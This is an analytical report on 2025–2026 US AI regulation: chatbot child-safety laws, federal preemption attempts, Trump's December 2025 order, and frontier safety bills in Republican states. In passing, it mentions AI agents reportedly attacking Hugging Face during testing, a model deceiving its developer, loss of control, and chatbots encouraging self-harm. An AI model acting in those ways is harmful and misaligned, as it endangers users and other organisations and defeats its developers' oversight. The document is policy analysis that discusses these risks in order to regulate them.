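California's legislature passed two companion-chatbot bills in 2025, and on 13 October Governor Newsom signed the milder one, SB 243, by state senator Steve Padilla. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. They must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user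 at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

SB 243's rules for minors depend on whether the operator knows that a user is a minor. This avoids the loss of privacy that comes with age checks, but it also gives companies some reason not to find out how old their users are.

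California's AB 1064, written by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and sponsored by Common Sense Media, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or disordered eating, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it might lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. He had a point, because no developer can show that a language model will never encourage self-harm. Developers could have complied more easily with a bill that required reasonable precautions, as the negligence rule in the AI LEAD Act does.

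Newsom signed a stronger law a year later, in September 2026. Under that law, chatbot makers must evaluate the dangers their models pose to minors and explain what they did to remove them. They must also undergo an independent audit. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets the attorney general seek damages or the shutdown of a chatbot. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that some of the New York law's categories were too vague to show "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

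### Safety groups and their partners

Parents, their lawyers and child-protection groups did most of this work. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, and its founder, Jim Steyer, called New York's law the strongest in the country. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, welcomed Conway's ruling in a joint statement with one of Garcia's lawyers, Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project.

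Among safety groups, Encode had the closest ties to this movement, through the 2025 coalition against the moratorium. Another organisation with young founders, the Young People's Alliance, persuaded a North Carolina task force on child deaths to call for chatbot legislation. Its co-founder Mick Tobin told the task force that more than 25 deaths had been linked to chatbots, according to PerezUribe Guinassi in *NC lawmakers urged to hold AI chatbot companies accountable*. This figure is an advocate's count and does not establish that chatbots caused the deaths.

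Some legislators have addressed child safety and catastrophic risk in a single bill. A 2026 Utah proposal would have required frontier developers to publish a plan for each. A child-protection plan is easy to add to a law like SB 53, since the same official can fine companies for breaking either plan. Adding one also makes the bill harder to oppose, because opponents would be voting against child protections too.

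### Whether chatbot rules can do a second job

The tactic is practical for safety groups because a legal tool built for one harm can later serve another. Liability is the best example. If a model on the market hacked a hospital, the hospital could sue under the AI LEAD Act, just as a parent could sue over harm to a child. But several of the bill's tests concern the product at the time of sale or distribution, so a developer could argue that they do not cover a model it is still testing, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

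Damages also deter only companies that can pay them, and a catastrophe could cost more than any developer is worth. The AI LEAD Act lets a victim pursue the company that deployed a model if the developer is insolvent, but this doesn't help when the same company developed and deployed the model, as Character.AI did.

Audits may carry over better to catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require an audit of a company's plan for catastrophic risk, but California now requires one of a chatbot's risks to children. Auditors who learn to examine models and internal records for child safety could do the same for catastrophic risk if the legislature required it. Incident reporting is less promising, because the reports required by SB 243 would not show that a model had deceived its developer. From July 2027, companies must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred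 users to crisis services.

The GUARD Act would do even less about loss of control. Hawley's amendment bars the attorney general from writing rules on the development or general operation of AI systems beyond what the bill covers, so officials could not gradually turn the bill into a law on frontier models.

Republican votes on child safety also haven't reliably carried over to broader AI regulation. Hawley and Marsha Blackburn support both the GUARD Act and the frontier testing bill. Cruz voted for the GUARD Act, but the frontier testing bill has apparently not had a hearing in the committee he chairs. He and perhaps others treated protecting children as a separate issue from regulating AI in general.

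### The carve-out problem

The more serious objection is that Congress could exempt child-safety laws from preemption while preempting other state AI laws. A senator could tell parents that their state's protections for children were safe and still vote to preempt California's SB 53. The texts of the main proposals show that this risk is real, though it depends on who drafts the bill.

Cruz's 2025 compromise with Blackburn exempted child-safety laws that did not unduly burden AI systems, but it did not exempt frontier safety laws. Trump's December 2025 order on a national AI framework made a similar division. It directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, but not to propose preempting lawful state protections for children. The order has no such exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. Two New York laws take effect on 1 January 2027, a child-safety law on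 chatbots and the RAISE Act, which covers catastrophic risk. A federal statute on the order's terms could leave the chatbot law in force and displace the RAISE Act. It could also split a combined law like the one proposed in Utah, keeping the child-protection plan and striking out the other plan.

The bills that began with child safety take a different approach to state law. The GUARD Act would not affect state laws that protect chatbot users at least as well as it does. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states adopt stronger protections. Both bills set a federal floor, and neither would preempt state laws on frontier AI in exchange for protecting children. Lau and colleagues reported that in November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting a broader federal bill so that it too would preempt only weaker state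 laws. A carve-out for child safety laws matters much less under a floor, because a strong state law survives whether or not it concerns children.

Safety groups could not prevent the trade by staying away from the issue, because child-protection groups would still ask for an exemption and Cruz would still have a reason to offer one. Safety groups can only influence whether their partners accept the exemption as enough. In 2025 the burden test gave those partners their own reason to reject the deal. An exemption that fully protected child-safety laws would remove that reason, and safety groups would then have to persuade their partners to keep fighting for laws on catastrophic risk.

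## The defense bill, the December 2025 order and federal action against state laws

In November 2025, four months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium, Republican leaders in Congress made a second attempt to override state AI laws. They considered adding a provision to the NDAA, possibly together with rules to protect children online, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*. Child safety had also been part of the negotiations over the first attempt.

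### The attempt to use the defence bill

Unlike the budget bill, the NDAA needed Democratic votes in the Senate. But leaders negotiate its final text and can add a provision without a separate vote on it.

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise pushed for the provision. Trump endorsed the effort shortly after a White House visit by Nathan Leamer, whose organisation gets money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. A leaked draft executive order called for the administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal funds. The White House reportedly put the order on hold, but Trump signed a version in December that repeated, almost word for word, a clause on broadband money that longform.social had quoted from the draft.

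State officials led much of the public opposition. The National Conference of State Legislatures wrote to congressional leaders in October and issued a statement on 20 November. On 24 November, 300 state policymakers sent Congress a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published. A letter from 36 attorneys general followed on 25 November; 40 had signed the May letter against the moratorium. The privacy group EPIC lists these letters in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026).

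Alex Bores, whose RAISE Act was then awaiting Governor Hochul's signature, told Tech Brew that he did not want a patchwork of state laws in the long run either. He objected that Congress was trying to stop the states without solving the problem itself.

On 2 December Scalise conceded that the NDAA was not the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon, left-wing politicians and AI safety advocates. It does not show which of them changed minds in Congress, and there is no vote tally to examine because the provision never came to a vote.

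Transformer thought this defeat might hurt the industry more than the first, because the effort had failed despite Trump's endorsement. Leamer had also begun to support a federal framework that the industry would have considered too broad six months earlier. Transformer concluded that preemption without a real federal substitute was "dead in the water". That was a reasonable judgement about Congress, but Trump turned to an executive order nine days later.

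### What Trump ordered in December

On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. EPIC argues that the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, so neither a president nor an agency can set aside state law without Congress's authorization. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen advised in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress acted.

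The administration answers that Trump did not repeal any state laws. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a plan to challenge state laws that were already unconstitutional, preempted or otherwise unlawful. Trump repeated the patchwork argument and added that some states regulated conduct beyond their borders and that somebody had to restrain the worst laws until Congress passed a national standard. The legal question is therefore whether the powers he told agencies to use extend to state AI laws.

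His first instruction has the firmest legal basis. The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, and the Justice Department can ask a federal court to strike down an unconstitutional law. In the order, the White House mainly suggested arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it.

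Preemption and interstate commerce both look like difficult grounds for challenging the frontier safety laws. A preemption claim needs a federal rule that the state law conflicts with, and Trump had revoked the closest one, Biden's reporting requirement, in January 2025. The commerce argument is somewhat stronger. SB 53 treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike, which counts against the argument, but a Justice Department lawyer could quote safety groups' own statements that a few large states can set policy for the whole country.

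Second, the Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. Trump cited a statute on the Secretary's telecommunications functions, though a government department does not normally need special authority to publish its opinion of a law. The list would have no legal force, but other parts of the order depended on it. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. LawAI expected it to include Colorado's anti-discrimination law. The disclosure category worried safety groups more, because SB 53 consists largely of duties to publish and report.

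Third, the Commerce Department was to deny leftover BEAD broadband money to states with laws on the list, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". About $21 billion was likely to remain in the programme after states had paid for new networks, and they hoped to spend it on related work such as training and telehealth.

That phrase leaves open how much the law allows. Congress created BEAD in 2021, before any state had a general AI law, and in 2025 the Senate removed an AI condition that Cruz had tried to attach by statute. Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* reports that 164 state legislators asked for the full amount in December, arguing that Congress had made this spending central to the programme. Trump cited the BEAD statute and told the department to explain how inconsistent AI rules threatened broadband projects and the AI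 services that rely on them. It is hard to see how a rule about hiring software in Denver would affect rural broadband access.

Trump also asked other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law might keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money.

The fourth instruction, potentially the most dangerous for frontier safety laws, was for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Trump cited statutes for the broadband condition and the Commerce list but none for this one. The FCC regulates communications such as telephone and broadcast services, and it is not obvious that this authority covers a developer's plan for preventing a biological attack. EPIC and a group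 of attorneys general objected to preemption in an FCC proceeding within a week of the order. The FCC's deadline was 90 days after Commerce published its list, so a delay at Commerce would also delay the FCC.

Finally, Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws, and told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill had to leave in place lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the bill, so the task force could still sue over a child-protection law.

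### Missed deadlines and the March framework

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before her deadline. Commerce and the FTC missed their 11 March deadlines. Six weeks later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce's list of state laws, the broadband rules and the FTC statement were all unfinished or unannounced, and a White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* therefore appears to be wrong in claiming that Commerce published its list on 11 March and named SB 53.

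The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that runs BEAD, repeatedly postponed its guidance. In March its head, Arielle Roth, wanted more time to review comments. In April Lutnick told senators to expect the guidance within a couple of months, and in June Roth promised it for the summer. On 3 September NTIA released some of the money for another round of construction but left other uses to a later notice. NTIA would also have to identify in that notice the states that were ineligible because of their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

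At the end of September, six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were still asking for the guidance. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reports that New Hampshire had nearly $200 million waiting, more than ten times what it had received for construction. NTIA had not taken money from any state over its AI laws, but it was keeping every state waiting, including those without such laws. A legislator voting on an AI bill that spring could not have known whether it would cost the state money, and that uncertainty may have been enough to deter a cautious legislature from passing one.

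The legislative framework, released on 20 March, was four pages long and called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and doubted that Republicans could fit everything the White House wanted into one bipartisan bill. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Congress had not enacted it by the end of November. Meanwhile, White House officials were phoning Republican state legislators about particular bills.

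### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July, more than three months late, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices.
2. Consumers reasonably expect an AI system to try to give accurate answers.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may therefore deceive them.
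4. This is still deception if the company does it to obey a state law.
5. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with the federal act, and is "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict.

Implied preemption means that federal law overrides a conflicting state law even though Congress did not expressly say it would. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and adjusts the rankings to reduce racial disparities because it thinks a state requires this. If the company still advertises the software as purely accurate, the FTC might treat the advertisement as deceptive.

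EPIC replied that obeying a consumer-protection law does not deceive anyone, and that a company that ignores such a law is more likely to violate section 5. It also denied that the FTC could preempt state law through a policy statement. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the FTC framed the statement as guidance rather than a rule. A judge could find the FTC's reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

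The FTC also weakened its own case by accepting, in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that a company might avoid deception by telling the truth about what its model aims to do. The company in the example could then satisfy both the state and the FTC by adjusting its rankings and telling its customers. That would remove much of the conflict between the two laws, and therefore much of the argument for preemption.

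The FTC's theory barely applies to the frontier safety laws, because publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident does not change a model's output. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC's main example was out of date, because Colorado had already repealed the law. The FTC's draft referred to the "recently revised" version. Comments closed on 31 July, and the commission does not appear to have adopted a final statement since.

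### Colorado's lawsuit and rewrite

Colorado's law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a mortgage or a job, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 9 April Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser. It claimed that the law was too vague, burdened interstate commerce, denied equal protection, and violated free speech by making developers promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

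The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and a judge agreed the same day. Its complaint relied only on equal protection. The department argued that companies would have to adjust their systems by race and sex to avoid unintended disparities, and that the law unfairly exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. EPIC argues that laws like Colorado's mostly build on existing civil rights law, which already covers some unintended discrimination.

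Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) stopped Weiser from enforcing the law. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department had requested the pause together, so it was not a ruling against Colorado. The order protects companies from enforcement for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI did not have to make that request until the state had finished writing detailed rules. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

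Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement law on 14 May. It focuses on automated decisions that have serious consequences for people and relies mainly on notifying them. EPIC complained that it removed many important safety and testing requirements. The court had not ruled on either version by mid-November. At that point, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* listed only a lawyer's withdrawal since April.

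xAI's lawsuit probably strengthened people in Colorado who already wanted a weaker law. The state gave up its law 35 days after xAI sued, but Polis had told legislators that he had reservations about it when he signed it in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Enforcement was paused, so the legislature could also have waited to see whether the state won. Other states did not find out whether the original law was constitutional.

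### Was the order enforced?

An article in the National Law Review called the Justice Department's intervention in the Colorado case the first federal move against a state AI law under the December order, while Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* described it only as "consistent with" the order.

The court record favours the second description. Judge Daniel Domenico let the department intervene because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows the government to join equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. The department's announcement (Justice Department, 2026) quotes officials from its Civil Rights and Civil divisions and mentions neither the order nor the task force. The department's lawyers used neither of the grounds Trump had suggested, and they could have filed the same complaint without the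 order.

In August the department supported xAI in a second case, over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude images of real people. This time it filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's views, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department does not appear to have challenged any of the three frontier safety laws.

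| Instruction in the order | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | Announced 9 January, merged into a larger task force in October |
| Commerce list of onerous laws | 11 March | Apparently never published |
| Broadband condition | 11 March | Apparently no notice naming ineligible states |
| FTC statement | 11 March | Proposed 1 July, apparently not final |
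| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not yet due, without a list |
| Draft law for Congress | None | Four-page framework, 20 March |

The administration carried out the parts of the order that needed only a memo or a proposal. It had not taken the steps that would cost a state money or replace a state's disclosure rule with a federal one. It also made two court filings in support of the same policy, but no court had struck down a state law as a result.

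On 13 October Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases. The new body also coordinates prosecutions of criminals and foreign agents who misuse AI, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains. It can still coordinate civil lawsuits, but its remit is no longer limited to challenging state laws, as the old task force's was.

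### More bills, with narrower aims

States kept proposing AI laws after the order. EPIC counted more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and around 1,400 in 2026 as of July. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, also found that state AI regulation expanded in 2026 (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

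The number of bills introduced is a weak measure of what states achieve, though, because more than 80 per cent fail. It also doesn't show which bills legislators weakened before introducing them. In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that legislators had retreated from broad laws, including laws on bias, and were returning with more targeted ones. It attributed the retreat to governors who had vetoed or derailed the earlier bills as too hard on the industry. Colorado fits this account well, since it replaced its broad law on discrimination and passed a law to protect minors from chatbots in the same year.

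The frontier safety laws, which were already narrow, did better. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois followed with its audit law in 2026. If Trump meant to deter states from regulating frontier developers, he had little success in the states that mattered most to safety groups.

### Fighting an order instead of a bill

Safety groups were less prominent after December. They had been part of the coalition against the NDAA provision, and LawAI analysed the order section by section, but much of the public opposition to the agencies' actions came from EPIC. The Colorado docket lists no filings by safety groups or any other outside organisation. Colorado's law dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, so safety groups had some reason to leave it to others.

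Their methods were also better suited to Congress. To defeat the NDAA provision, opponents had to persuade leaders that it would endanger a bill they needed to pass. Letters from state officials and calls to senators can do that, and the fight ended when Scalise gave way. Trump could sign an order without a vote. His opponents then had to watch several agencies at once, and no final vote could end the matter.

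If the moratorium had passed, many state AI laws would have become unenforceable at once. Under the order, each law stays in force until a judge blocks it or the state gives in. The administration therefore has to win case by case, which gives the states a large advantage, and delay usually helps them.

But a state's attorney general, not a safety group, decides whether to fight a lawsuit, settle or agree to a pause. An outside group can usually do little more than file a brief. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in the November 2026 elections, which may help. But party does not reliably predict whether an attorney general will fight, since Weiser, also a Democrat, agreed to pause Colorado's law within three weeks of xAI's lawsuit.

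## Populist-right allies and safety bills in Republican states

Trump's December 2025 order threatened states that already had AI laws. In Republican states, White House officials also tried to stop such laws before legislators passed them. This brought the officials into conflict with the populist right, the nationalist and religious-conservative wing of the president's coalition. The populist right distrusts large technology companies, and several of its best-known figures had turned against the race to build advanced AI. Safety groups hoped these allies could help them pass laws on frontier AI in states that Democrats do not control.

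### Why parts of the right turned against rapid AI development

Much of the distrust is older than the fight over AI. Before Trump returned to office, the activist Laura Loomer attacked his plan to hire Sriram Krishnan as an AI adviser, and many populists resented technology companies for bringing in foreign engineers on work visas. Woolf describes a coalition divided between Silicon Valley figures such as Elon Musk and nationalists such as Steve Bannon. On the night he helped turn Marsha Blackburn against the 2025 moratorium compromise, Bannon told the Wall Street Journal, "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade." His complaint is about how much power a few companies have, and someone could share it without expecting an AI catastrophe. Fear of unemployment adds to the complaint, and Josh Hawley used that fear to promote his testing bill.

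Other conservatives worry most about children. Angela Paxton, the Texas state senator who opposed the moratorium, had worked as a teacher and school counsellor for more than 20 years. She wanted Texas to keep regulating lightly to avoid holding back innovation, but told Woolf "it's really important that we don't beta-test on our kids".

The moratorium also offended people who thought such decisions belonged to the states. Marjorie Taylor Greene called it "a violation of state rights". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation recalled Hawley's view as "we've gotta burn this proposal to the ground".

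The religious objection is more radical. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI traced it to the evangelical belief that God created people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. He thought the real issue on the right was "man's place in the cosmos". Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's *War Room* show and wrote a book against transhumanism, called building such systems "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". He objected to making an image of the human mind and then something greater, which he called "a de facto God".

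Allen's objection is the closest to safety groups' main concern, since both are about machines that surpass people. But many safety researchers would be satisfied by proof that such a machine would stay under human control, while Allen would object even if it worked perfectly.

Some religious critics of AI do not want it to slow down. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly". One of them, Jeff Grenell, worried mainly that AI was replacing critical thought. He tells the pastors he trains to let AI write an outline but not a manuscript.

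### Groups and statements that link the two sides

The Alliance for Secure AI talks to conservatives about both current harms and long-term risks. Its spokeswoman, Peyton Hornberger, told Woolf that critics of AI had "two big buckets" of concerns: harms that people can already see, such as chatbots that worsen a mental health crisis, and existential threats. The group can therefore start with a parent's worry about chatbots and go on to the possibility that developers will lose control of a model.

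The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank in Virginia, came to AI safety through family policy. It had strongly supported Trump but became critical of his approach to AI, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Michael Toscano, who directs its Family First Technology Initiative, could criticise the White House without sounding like a Democrat, which few safety groups could do.

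In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to modern AI.

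The statement showed that people who disagreed about almost everything else could ask for the same thing. Signing it committed them to little, because they did not have to agree on who would enforce a ban or how to measure consensus. Legislators in Republican states soon had to take a position on a much more modest requirement that companies publish safety plans, which the president opposed.

### Utah's HB 286

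Doug Fiefia, a Republican in his first term in the Utah House, once managed a team at Google that helped other companies use Google's early AI model. He told AP that large technology companies "were worried about making money, not doing right for the human race" (*Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*, 2026). In January 2026 he introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act.

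Fiefia promoted the bill mainly with the story of Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, but the bill also covered catastrophic risk. As amended in committee, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) used almost the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Companies above both thresholds would have had much the same duties as in California, including publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Fiefia added a requirement that a company publish and follow a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. He set the maximum fines at New York's level.

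Fiefia's definition of an incident was broader than California's in two ways. Even if nobody was hurt, a developer would have had to report any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Fiefia, a Republican, had written some of the early-warning rules that safety groups had failed to get in Democratic states.

A House committee approved the bill on 27 January by eight votes to none, with two members absent or not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Kirk Cullimore, the state Senate majority leader, a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gave no legal reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the memo, cited a source who said that White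 House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

The memo probably did not cause the first delay. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* shows that the House "circled" the bill, or set it aside, on 5 February, a week before the memo. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead reported that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, had it circled a few days after the memo. White House officials may already have been talking to Fiefia by 5 February, so private pressure could still explain the delay. The memo made the bill harder to revive. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws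 under scrutiny*.

The bill never reached the Senate, although some news reports later said it died there. On 6 March, the House filed it among the bills it had not passed, according to BillTrack50. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew it.

### The argument among Utah Republicans

The bill's Senate sponsor, Republican Michael McKell, said that the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them. Toscano replied that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had pushed harder than anyone to relax controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, which Toscano considered a far greater danger than Fiefia's bill. "So they want it both ways," he said. He had a point about the White House's inconsistency. One could object on security grounds that a careless safety plan might reveal a company's weak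 defences to an enemy, but Fiefia's bill let companies remove anything that would endanger national security before publishing.

Daniel McCay, a Republican state senator, objected that the bill went well beyond child safety and "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". It did go well beyond child safety, and Fiefia's speeches about Adam Raine did not prepare people for that. McCay's prediction about innovation is hard to believe, because the duties depended on a developer's size and computing power. An AI start-up in Salt Lake City would not have been covered, and a large company could not have avoided the duties simply by moving its offices to Texas.

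Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said that regulation "should be left to the states". More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump in a letter on 3 March to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They argued that state AI laws were consistent with conservative principles. Advocates in Utah paid for billboards attacking Sacks.

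None of this saved the bill, but defying the White House does not seem to have hurt Fiefia. He challenged McCay for his Senate seat and won the Republican primary on 23 June with 69.5 per cent of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia had made AI central to his campaign, though voters may have had other reasons to replace McCay. The result shows that a Republican could oppose the White House on AI and still win a primary in a safely Republican state, which other legislators could not have known in February.

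Fiefia told a Washington audience in December that he would bring the bill back in the coming session. Utah legislators were also considering whether to require independent audits, and how to prevent a conflict of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Illinois had already addressed part of that problem in its audit law.

### Nebraska keeps the chatbot rules

Nebraska state senator Tanya Storer, a Republican, introduced the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, LB 1083, on 15 January 2026. She cited a California teenager's suicide as well as reports that AI systems had given instructions for making dangerous weapons, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots*.

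The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) resembles Fiefia's bill but differs in two useful ways. It would have let the state attorney general update the definition of a frontier model each year, so the law would not have depended indefinitely on a computing threshold that developers might outgrow. Its child-safety duties would also have covered smaller companies, applying to providers with $25 million in revenue and a chatbot with at least a million monthly users.

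Nobody testified against the frontier bill at the hearing on 9 February. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) lists the Secure AI Project, the state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the Nebraska Family Alliance among the bill's supporters. Safety groups had hoped for this kind of coalition, in which a technical organisation and religious conservatives support the same bill.

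The committee then voted 7–0 to advance the bill, but with an amendment that replaced its entire text with another senator's bill, which dealt only with chatbots that imitate people. The substitute would have banned minors from using humanlike features and let users sue for up to $10,000 per incident, which Storer's text did not. But it dropped the plans for catastrophic risk, the reports of stolen weights and the protection for whistleblowers.

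Axios' *Scoop* (April 2026) reported that White House officials had sought changes to bills from legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee. Sources told Axios that the officials had pressed legislators to weaken or abandon the bills, while a source familiar with the matter said the talks were part of broader conversations about the president's priorities. Nobody has said publicly that the White House asked for the substitute in Nebraska, so the senators may have preferred chatbot rules anyway.

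LB 1083 failed even in its new form when the legislature indefinitely postponed it on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083*. A different bill, which had passed 49 to 0, became law the same day. It combined rules on farm data with a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, according to FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act*. Storer proposed a study of AI risks to public safety between sessions, a modest way to keep the other half of her bill under consideration.

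### Tennessee, Florida and other states

In Tennessee, Republican senator Ken Yager had introduced a bill for safety and child-protection plans like those in Utah and Nebraska. At a hearing on 7 April, he said he had amended it "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. He explained that the bill no longer regulated a company simply for being a frontier developer and now covered "only chatbots".

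NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, had already made an argument for removing that half of the bill. It correctly pointed out that the child-safety exemption in Trump's December order did not cover disclosure of catastrophic risks or fines for frontier developers. This gave legislators who wanted to avoid a fight with the president a reason to delete those provisions.

Public records conflict on whether Yager's bill became law. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* shows no action after the House version reached the Senate on 20 April, but the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* includes it. If it passed with Yager's changes, the law covers chatbots but not frontier AI.

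Child-protection provisions did not always help AI bills pass. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, supported a bill that would have required parental controls on minors' use of AI and barred AI systems from using people's likenesses without permission. It passed the state Senate overwhelmingly in March, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. DeSantis added AI to the agenda of a special session the next month. In Louisiana and Missouri, AI bills stalled because of the administration's resistance, according to AP.

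Calling a legislator was much easier for the administration than carrying out the December order. A lawsuit needs a legal theory and a judge who accepts it, and withholding a grant requires a formal notice, but a call or a one-sentence letter from the White House required none of these. This pressure also worked on legislators who had no objection to the bill but did not want to quarrel with a president their voters liked.

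In Illinois, by contrast, Republicans voted for a stricter frontier AI law despite the administration's opposition. But they were in the minority, so they could not have stopped the bill and had less reason to oppose it. In Utah and Florida, a Republican leader could end a bill by leaving it off the agenda, so the White House needed to persuade only a few people.

### Whose bills were they?

In April 2026, *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, an article in the conservative Washington Examiner, argued that Encode and the Secure AI Project had driven the division between Trump and Republican legislators. It listed both groups' ties to the left. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, had interned for a left-wing Democratic congresswoman, and said in 2023 that most of the group's money came from the philanthropies of the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Nick Beckstead, who leads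 the Secure AI Project, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also gives heavily to Democrats.

The Examiner also described how the two groups worked:

- In Nebraska they hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other, shortly before Storer introduced her bill. Together they spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there between January and mid-March.
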